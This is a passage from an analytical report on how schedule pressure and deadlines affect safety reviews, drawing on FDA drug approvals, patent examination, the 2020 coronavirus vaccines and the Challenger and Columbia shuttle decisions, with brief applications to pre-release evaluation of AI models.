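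The best data come from two companies that tried to escape the trap. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. It built a game that let employees experience the trap in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by an average of 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that had not. The more motivated plants may have joined first, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

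At British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months of a similar programme. The managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on, and the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team stopped the wasteful burning of butane with a fix its members had known about for eight years. The work took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year.

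These cases are good evidence that the trap exists and that people can get out of it, but weaker evidence of how common it is. This is because Repenning and Sterman were studying improvement programmes, and their later paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors* (2002), makes clear that they built the theory inductively from a single firm.

### The firms that decided fast and looked at more

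Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) is the best-known evidence that decisions can be both fast and careful. In 1984 and 1985, she and her colleagues interviewed 53 top managers at eight American microcomputer firms about ten large decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. Four firms took six weeks to four months to decide, and the other four took six to eighteen months. She puts the averages at 2.8 and 14 months.

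Eisenhardt found no link between a firm's speed and how much power was concentrated in the chief executive, or how much conflict there was. Existing theory had suggested that fast firms would consult fewer people, study less and leave more to a powerful boss. Five other habits separated the fast firms from the slow ones.

The fast teams tracked orders, cash, scrap and engineering progress daily or weekly and held an average of 2.5 operations meetings a week, so they already knew the state of the business when they had to make a decision. One slow firm instead spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

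The fast firms also compared several options at once. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed money and pursued an alliance, a share offering, bank loans and venture capital at the same time. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly signed with its second choice. Another firm, Presidential, spent nine months on one product plan that collapsed, then needed five more months to find another. The difference in the number of options was modest, however, with fast firms considering two to four per decision and slow firms considering two.

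Chief executives who decided fast took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two very experienced people. One such chief executive joined a firm that had nobody suitable, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for some 15 years. The fast teams tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. They also settled the details along with the decision, including budgets, schedules and what to do if it went wrong.

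The slow firms did not use their extra months to deliberate better. At a firm called Alpha, the chief executive worked mostly alone on one product idea for most of a year, and his team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting. He then picked a new idea without consulting anyone and, in his words, "shoved it down their throats". Under pressure from the board, the chief executive of another slow firm chose a strategy he had never discussed within the company. Both firms delayed for a long time until a deadline forced a snap decision. This is a reason to ask how reviewers will spend extra weeks before granting them.

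Eisenhardt also linked speed to success. Sales at the fast firms grew strongly afterwards, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another's sales fell by 30 percent. She rightly calls this evidence "tenuous". A study of eight firms in one booming industry can't separate the effect of speed from that of a good product, and a healthy company may find decisions easier to make. She also drew her conclusions from the same firms she used to illustrate them. An earlier study, Bourgeois and Eisenhardt's *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (1988), also linked fast decisions to good results, but it covered only four firms, in the same industry, so it adds little independent support.

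### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The students in Kruglanski's experiments had little at stake and no expertise, and professional evaluators may resist first impressions better. Pressure probably still pushes evaluators in the same direction, since the effect appeared with several kinds of task and pressure. Accountability is less certain to help them, because its effect may depend on who asks for the justification. The students had to justify a judgement that might prove wrong, but a tester who answers to the executive in charge of the launch may feel more pressure to be quick than to be right.

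The factory findings fit AI testing well in one respect, because tests lose value as models change, much as pumps wear out. A safety team that spends every week running old tests for the next release will have no suitable tests for the release after it. Outsiders don't know how fast tests lose value at any AI company, and the 5 percent in the illustration was chosen only for convenience.

The firms Eisenhardt studied resemble AI developers most closely, with rapid technical change and rivals close behind, and two of the habits she described would be easy to copy. A company could give reviewers current data throughout development and prepare for a delayed or restricted launch alongside the full one. But even the quickest decisions she studied took six weeks, three times as long as the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. And nobody can track the chance of a rare catastrophe daily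 the way Zap tracked its orders.

Eisenhardt's finding about vetoes is her most awkward one for safety reviewers. An executive at Presidential complained that consensus gave everyone a veto and that "nothing got accomplished", whereas the fast firms let everybody speak and then let the chief executive decide. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice and the company's leadership can act without it. This arrangement suits a product decision that mostly affects the firm. But if a frontier model fails badly, the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision, and measuring success by sales, as Eisenhardt did, would miss that harm.

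None of these researchers asked AI company staff about their deadlines. A useful survey would cover both former and current staff and collect specifics, such as which tests they dropped before the last release and who agreed to it. Asking whether they feel rushed would mostly measure their mood, and Kruglanski's results suggest that the most rushed might be the most confident that they had done enough.

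## Drug, vaccine and patent reviewers working to deadlines

Drug regulators and patent offices record the date of every decision, and researchers can often tell years later which decisions were bad, so these offices are the best places to measure how deadlines affect review. The evidence is strong for patents and disputed for drugs. In 2008, a Harvard political scientist and economists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began arguing about whether drugs approved just before a deadline are more dangerous. The coronavirus vaccines are a different kind of case. The FDA cleared them in 2020, within a year of the virus's discovery, but refused to shorten one part of the wait.

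### How the user-fee clock works

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no binding deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained more about its slowness than about its decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the agency, drug companies and patients' groups. The companies would pay fees, the FDA would use them to hire more reviewers, and patients would get new drugs sooner.

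*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs, which run from when a company submits its application. The agency has six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that significantly improves on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative. It had 12 months for other drugs until 1997, when Congress renewed the scheme and the limit fell to 10. The agency is supposed to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten.

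If reviewers miss the deadline, the drug stays off the market by default. But missing too many deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which pay its reviewers. Once a deadline has passed, the drug can't count towards the target for on-time reviews, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The deadlines also changed when approvals happened. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it hadn't already done so. For priority drugs under the new deadline, that chance was about eight times higher in month six than in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was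 no such peak before the Act. When the deadline for other drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to anything except the deadline.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

It is much harder to establish whether the late rush made drugs less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, including after the deadline. In Vivo Blog (2008) reported the main results as odds ratios of 5.5 for withdrawal from the market and 4.4 for a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

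These figures are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances, so a drug approved just before its deadline was roughly five times as likely to be withdrawn.

The FDA objected at once. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency had tried and failed to confirm the numbers, and that its own were "considerably different". According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, he also pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

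In July Carpenter admitted that the paper had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" too. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* adds figures for a longer period.

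| Share of drugs with a later black-box warning or safety withdrawal | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original paper | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The gap stays at about ten percentage points throughout, but the relative risk falls from nearly five times to about twice. The corrected percentages also rest on few drugs, 13 of 88 (15 percent) and 11 of 226 (five percent), so reclassifying a handful would change the result substantially. If only 88 of 314 approvals came just before a deadline, Throckmorton's "vast majority" must come from sorting them differently. The two sides apparently disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group, as well as about which had caused problems.

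The 2012 follow-up covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease treated, the number of existing drugs for it, the company's experience, priority status, and the year of submission. Carpenter and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. Safety alerts were also more common. So were cases where a form of the drug later left the market for any reason, but that difference could easily have been chance.

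Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this stage, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hurried label can hurt patients even when the drug was rightly approved, because doctors use the label to decide what dose to give and which patients shouldn't take the drug.

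The incentives make this explanation believable. A missed deadline is visible immediately and has a known penalty, while a bad approval may take years to be recognized and may never damage anyone's reputation.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the follow-up too, saying that it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and more controls, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". In 2017 Schick, Miller and colleagues studied 219 drugs from an internal FDA database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Approval close to the deadline predicted neither. Priority review did predict new boxed warnings, with an odds ratio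 of 3.51, but the shorter review time may have little to do with this. Mezher (2017) noted in *FDA Officials* that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk.

An agency studying its own mistakes has a stake in the result, as does a professor defending his best-known finding, so it helps to have a study by a separate group. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near the deadline, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.05. They counted official safety communications as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings, which is a broader measure than the FDA's, so the two 2017 results don't flatly contradict each other.

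Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, which is evidence against the idea that quick reviews are careless. The most likely reason is that easy applications finish early and doubtful ones take the whole review period. If so, drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed them.

Even the FDA says that approvals cluster at the deadline, so the dispute doesn't cast doubt on the effect on timing. There is probably a modest link with later safety problems, but nobody has shown that haste caused it. These comparisons also can't show whether drugs became less safe overall after 1992, because they include only drugs approved under the deadlines.

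### The December rush

Researchers can get around the problem of doubtful applications by looking at dates unrelated to the application. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that American regulators made 15 percent of their approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8 percent. In a sample from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea, the figure was 21 percent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

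None of these regulators had a formal target for December. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending reviews before a break. Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger in years when December was especially busy.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the pattern remained after controls for disease, popularity and priority status, which suggests that officials were not simply saving the hardest cases for last. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest, so the pattern does not appear to come from companies timing risky applications to arrive in a busy month. The main weakness is the outcome measure, which relies on adverse effects that doctors, patients and companies suspect, without requiring proof that the drug caused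 them.

The December figures matter for AI companies that set their own release dates. If Cohen and colleagues are right, reviewers may rush simply because people like to finish things before a holiday, even when no law or contract imposes that date.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

Patent review is a better test because examiners' time limits change for reasons unrelated to the applications in front of them. The elapsed time before a final answer may be several years, but an application gets an average of only 19 reviewer hours, which include reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments.

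The default also favours the applicant. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it, even for lack of time, must grant the patent, which gives the holder a legal monopoly. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market if the FDA runs out of time to review it.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) is based on an odd feature of the patent office's pay scale. Each step up cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15 percent. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For simple tools, such as the hammer Wasserman mentioned when answering questions from the Senate, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

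Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so the results can't be explained by lenient examiners being promoted faster. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small groups of specialists, so promoted examiners don't systematically get better inventions. Because examiners are promoted after different lengths of service, they could separate the effect of having less time from the effect of experience. Experience alone seemed to make examiners slightly stricter, but their grant rates jumped when a promotion cut their review time.

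As examiners' hours per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to show that combining several earlier documents would have been obvious. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as many hours as a grade 7 examiner.

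This is much closer to a causal test than the drug studies, but it isn't perfect. At the two highest promotions, examiners also gain the right to sign off some or all of their own decisions, so less supervision could explain part of the change there. The earlier promotions cut hours without changing supervision, so Frakes and Wasserman can examine those separately.

A higher grant rate is also bad only if the extra patents are bad. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly. This has some support, since owners renewed the later patents less often and other inventors cited them less. Some patent lawyers dislike the premise. When the two professors took a proposal for more examination time to congressional staff, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) complained that worrying about "bad patents"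 had badly harmed the American patent system. That objection is about how many patents there should be, and it doesn't affect the finding that examiners with less time examine applications less thoroughly.

Giving patent examiners more time for each application would be expensive. The office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year. Spending ten extra hours on each of 400,000 applications would take four million hours, or a full year's work for more than 2,000 examiners. Without those extra examiners, inventors would wait longer, which hurts applicants with good inventions as much as those with bad ones.

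### How the 2020 vaccines saved time

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before they pay for the next. In phase 1 they give the vaccine to a few dozen people to look for obvious harm. In phase 2 they test doses and immune responses in hundreds of people, and in phase 3 they give the vaccine to thousands or tens of thousands to test whether it prevents disease. They expand production when the results look good. The process often takes around ten years, and much of that is waiting, because developers don't want to pay for a factory for a vaccine that may fail.

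In 2020 companies and governments overlapped these stages. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus in January. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on March 16. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began testing in people in late April and wrote a single trial plan covering phases 1 to 3. Moderna and Pfizer started their large trials on July 27, while still following the first volunteers. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000.

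Moderna and Pfizer made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Under Operation Warp Speed, a programme announced on May 15, 2020, the US government paid for much of Moderna's development and production. In July it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine. When the FDA did so on December 11, Pfizer had doses ready, and American hospitals gave the first injections three days later.

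Regulators also started reviewing files before they were complete. In a rolling submission, a company sends each part of its file when that part is finished. The European Medicines Agency began its rolling review of the Pfizer vaccine on October 6, more than a month before anyone knew the result of the large trial. This gave reviewers more time without delaying the decision. Pfizer later used a rolling submission for its full American licence, beginning in May 2021, and the FDA granted it on August 23.

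Running stages in parallel requires more money but does not reduce observation time. Some of that money is wasted. Australia, for instance, had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers abandoned in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

AI developers could copy this by giving evaluators unfinished versions of a model, as they are supposed to do for embedded evaluators. It would work less well if the model kept changing. The vaccine that hospitals gave in December had the same basic formula as the one volunteers received in July, but a developer may keep training a model until shortly before release, and some early test results would then come from a different model.

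### The two months that the FDA would not give up

On October 6, 2020, the FDA published its conditions for emergency use of a coronavirus vaccine. It wanted data from the large trials with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so researchers had to have followed at least half of the participants for that long. This worked as a minimum waiting period, however early the reviewers finished. The FDA's vaccine scientists expected most harmful immune reactions to appear within about six weeks of a dose. They also wanted some evidence that protection would last beyond the first few weeks, when it is usually strongest.

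The timing was politically contentious because the presidential election was on November 3 and President Donald Trump had been promising a vaccine around then. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, so even a volunteer injected on the first day, July 27, would not reach the two-month mark until the middle of October. Half the participants would not reach it until November. In September Trump said that the White House might not approve tougher standards, and the FDA's draft stayed there for about two weeks. When the FDA made the condition public, Trump called it a "political hit job".

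The FDA prevailed partly because it also published the two-month condition in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers on October 22. It posted the papers on October 6, and the White House cleared the formal guidance the same day. Once the papers were public, blocking the guidance would have meant overruling the agency in front of the experts who were about to discuss the condition.

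The companies had little reason to fight the FDA over it. Nine vaccine makers had pledged on September 8 to apply only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They also needed the public to trust their vaccines. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would take a coronavirus vaccine fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. On October 16, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company expected its safety data in the third week of November, which made an application before the election unrealistic.

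It probably also helped that the FDA set the two-month figure in early October, before anyone knew the results. A month later, people could have said that the agency was holding back a vaccine known to work, and the figure might have been much harder to defend.

Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90 percent effective, reached the safety milestone the following week, and applied on November 20. Counted from the announcement, the rule delayed the application by at most 11 days. The full delay may have been somewhat longer, because Pfizer had planned to look at its data earlier, after 32 cases of the disease, but dropped that plan after discussions with the FDA.

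The FDA's advisers met in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. The next morning Trump told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, on Twitter to get the vaccines out. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine that day or resign, which Hahn disputed. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. Because the follow-up was complete and the advisers had already voted, the pressure could bring the decision forward by hours at most. Moderna's vaccine went through the same steps a week later.

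### What the trials could not show

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, turned out to be a rare side effect of both vaccines, mostly in teenage boys and young men after the second dose. The FDA added a warning on June 25, 2021, more than six months after it had authorised the Pfizer vaccine. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later counted 1,626 cases among roughly 192 million vaccinated people, or about one in 118,000.

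Pfizer's trial was too small to reliably detect myocarditis. A longer trial would hardly have helped, because most of these patients fell ill within days of a dose. If a side effect strikes one person in *n*, researchers must vaccinate about 3*n* people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. At one in 118,000, that is more than 350,000 people, and fewer than 22,000 received the vaccine in the trial. The rate was much higher in boys of 16 and 17, at about one in 9,400 second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, but researchers would have had to vaccinate about 28,000 boys of that age to have the same chance of seeing a case. Some of the advisers who voted no in December had objected that the trial included very few 16- and 17-year-olds, though they didn't predict myocarditis.

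More time would also have shown that protection faded. Pfizer's trial later showed that protection against illness fell from about 96 percent in the first two months to about 84 percent after four months. If officials had known this in December 2020, they would almost certainly still have authorised the vaccine, though they might have planned for boosters sooner.

Some problems appear only after millions of people have received a drug or vaccine, so officials need to monitor it after approval and be ready to act on the results. On April 13, 2021, American officials recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later with a warning. The process is much slower for ordinary drugs, with a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first safety problem in the study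 by Downing and colleagues. The vaccine's problem emerged faster partly because few drugs reach so many people so quickly, but also because health officials had been monitoring for problems from the first day.

### What slow approval costs

In early December 2020 the coronavirus was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA did. Some people died who would have lived if American vaccination had started earlier, but not every death in those nine days can be counted against the agency, because doses were scarce and a first injection takes more than a week to give much protection. A longer minimum wait would have led to more deaths. The two-month minimum was a reasonable compromise because it covered only the period in which most reactions were likely to appear.

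The delay is longer for ordinary drugs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, says the FDA takes more than a year on average to decide on a drug, after more than a decade of research. It adds that such obstacles lead companies to develop fewer drugs, so some patients go without treatments that would otherwise exist.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, is one of the few attempts to weigh the benefits of faster drug review against its harms. They estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the law the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety, which they put at about 56,000 years of life lost. Even their lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that. The comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on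 sale with new warnings, but that harm would have to be very large to reverse the result.

Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed December reviews caused at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They calculated this from 77 approvals each December, assuming that each drug drew 20 percent more adverse event reports than the usual 1,200 and that 7.6 percent of the extra reports were deaths. The figure is rough because it treats deaths suspected to be caused by the drugs as proven. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many lives the drugs saved. If regulators are generally too cautious, hasty December reviews might do more good than harm, though Cohen and colleagues say that relaxing standards only before the holidays would be a strange way to correct this.

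The user-fee law set deadlines and also paid for more staff, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the deadlines. Staff at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as quick at less risk. The patent results support at least part of this, since examiners with more hours did more thorough work. It is less certain that the FDA would have stayed quick without a deadline, because it was slow before it had one.

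Cohen and colleagues suggest smaller changes. A regulator could cap a month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or put drugs approved just before a holiday in a "holding tank" and look at them again in January. The second idea delays only the decisions most likely to have been hurried, and only by a few weeks, so it would burden patients far less than a longer review for every drug. It is also much narrower than the compulsory waiting periods some people now want for every frontier AI model.

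Better monitoring can reduce the harm from approving a drug too early by letting the regulator act on its risks sooner, which makes a shorter wait for approval easier to justify. The AJMC reported that after Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to monitor approved drugs in 2007, the median time to a first safety action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 among drugs that had one within five years. There was no clear change across all drugs, so the gain was limited to problems that surfaced early.

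## NASA launch decisions under schedule pressure

NASA, the American space agency, could not reverse a space shuttle launch the way a regulator can take a bad drug off the market, because nobody could shut down the solid rocket boosters once they were burning. Seven astronauts died on Challenger in 1986 and seven more on Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger's launch, reviewers had one evening to consider how the cold would affect the part that failed. Columbia's managers had more time, but they never got the evidence they needed during its 16-day flight.

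### The evening before Challenger's launch

NASA had a four-level review process before the Challenger launch, according to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA managers then reviewed the certificates. The reviews for Challenger ended on January 15, 1986. None of the paperwork mentioned trouble with the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the boosters, although NASA had listed them since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

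On January 27, managers called off the launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 11 hours of hard frost. At a 2 p.m. meeting, managers discussed how the cold would affect the launch pad's drains and emergency showers, but nobody raised the O-rings. Half an hour later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, met in Utah because the forecast alarmed them. Allan McDonald, their colleague at the launch site, got them a predicted launch-time temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them.

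An O-ring had to spring back quickly as the joint opened at ignition, but cold made the rubber stiff. The commission describes a test Thiokol ran in early 1985 to measure whether a ring could stay in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

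In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. The second began at 8:45, with charts arriving by fax, some handwritten. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters for NASA, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol could have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

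Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot, but both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers.

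At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept objecting in person at the launch site, without success. Around 11:30 two Marshall managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about the ships that would collect the used boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later.

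### The shifted burden of proof

In an ordinary launch review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He couldn't, so he dropped his objection. He said he didn't notice until days later that the roles had switched.

The switch in the burden of proof changed the default at the deadline from waiting to launching, without anyone announcing it. Suppose the evidence put the chance of a fatal leak at one in ten. A manager who needs proof of safety will wait, because nobody would call those odds safe, but a manager with the same evidence who needs proof of danger will launch, because the rocket will probably work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly couldn't have proved that the joints would fail, since five of the six held.

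The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight because it didn't know where the ice would go. NASA's managers were used to hearing a plain "no-go" and took this as something milder. The commission blamed Rockwell for being ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it also thought NASA had again appeared to want proof that launching was dangerous.

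In his defence, Mulloy told the commission that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that the shuttle might not be able to fly until April if the rule stood. His objection had some basis, since the limit of 53°F was just the coldest temperature anyone had tried, and soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. But NASA could have waited one day without adopting a permanent rule.

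The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The participants looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about one in 300. Somebody could have worked this out in an hour during the previous months, but it was much harder to think of during an argument at ten at night.

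### Two explanations for the launch

Many people concluded that the managers knew the Challenger launch was dangerous and accepted the danger to protect the schedule. The commission gave this view some support when it concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned the company in July 1985 that it might lose the booster contract to a competitor if it didn't fix the O-rings.

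NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that nine flights a year was already straining staff. Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before Challenger's last flight, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle less than five minutes before its planned lift-off.

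The sociologist Diane Vaughan has a different explanation, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. In *Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006), she argues that engineers and managers came to see a known fault as acceptable because the shuttle kept surviving it. Each decision to accept some damage became the precedent for the next. The warnings were also easy to explain away, because a clean flight might follow a bad one, or the damage might have an unusual cause, such as a record cold spell. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed to be a sign the shuttle was working as expected.

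The designers of the shuttle's O-rings expected no erosion. On the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded one ring by 53 thousandths of an inch. Engineers then calculated that the worst possible erosion was 90 thousandths and found that a ring could still seal after losing 95 thousandths, so NASA kept flying. In April 1985, a ring in another joint lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, and the gas damaged the backup ring behind it.

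Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until NASA had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's. NASA also raised the pressure of the test that checked whether the rings sealed. The higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Problems in that joint rose from 12 percent of flights at the original test pressure to 88 percent at the final one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its records. The engineer who wrote the request told the commission's chairman that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

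Vaughan's explanation fits these years better than the idea that managers knowingly gambled. Thiokol's engineers helped justify the flights, and Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying in warmer weather. NASA also stopped launches for other faults and had called off Challenger's launch for crosswinds that same day, which managers who cared only about the schedule would be unlikely to do.

But normalisation explains the evening before the launch less well. By then several engineers no longer thought the fault was normal. Boisjoly had written in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and another engineer had begun a report in October with the word "HELP!" Vaughan says that managers felt safe because they had followed every rule. Yet NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme's senior managers about launch constraints, and those managers apparently never knew about this one.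 Most likely, years of success made the risk look small, and pressure from the customer then made Thiokol's managers willing to overrule the engineers who no longer believed it was small.

If a few managers gambled, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, their successors would probably make the same mistake.

### Columbia and the date on the screensaver

Seventeen years later, different managers made much the same mistake. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the schedule pressure to the International Space Station, which was $4 billion over budget in 2001. The White House and Congress put NASA on a kind of probation. To regain their trust, NASA promised to launch a connecting module called Node 2 on February 19, 2004.

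The target date for launching Node 2 was realistic when NASA chose it, but technical problems then used up the spare time in the schedule. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In December the shuttle programme estimated that Node 2 would probably launch between March 19 and April 19, but the official target stayed the same. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board believed the workforce.

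In the Columbia accident, the fault was foam insulation that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights. After the most recent of these, in October 2002, managers for the first time declined to class the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly. They set a deadline for explaining it that fell after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

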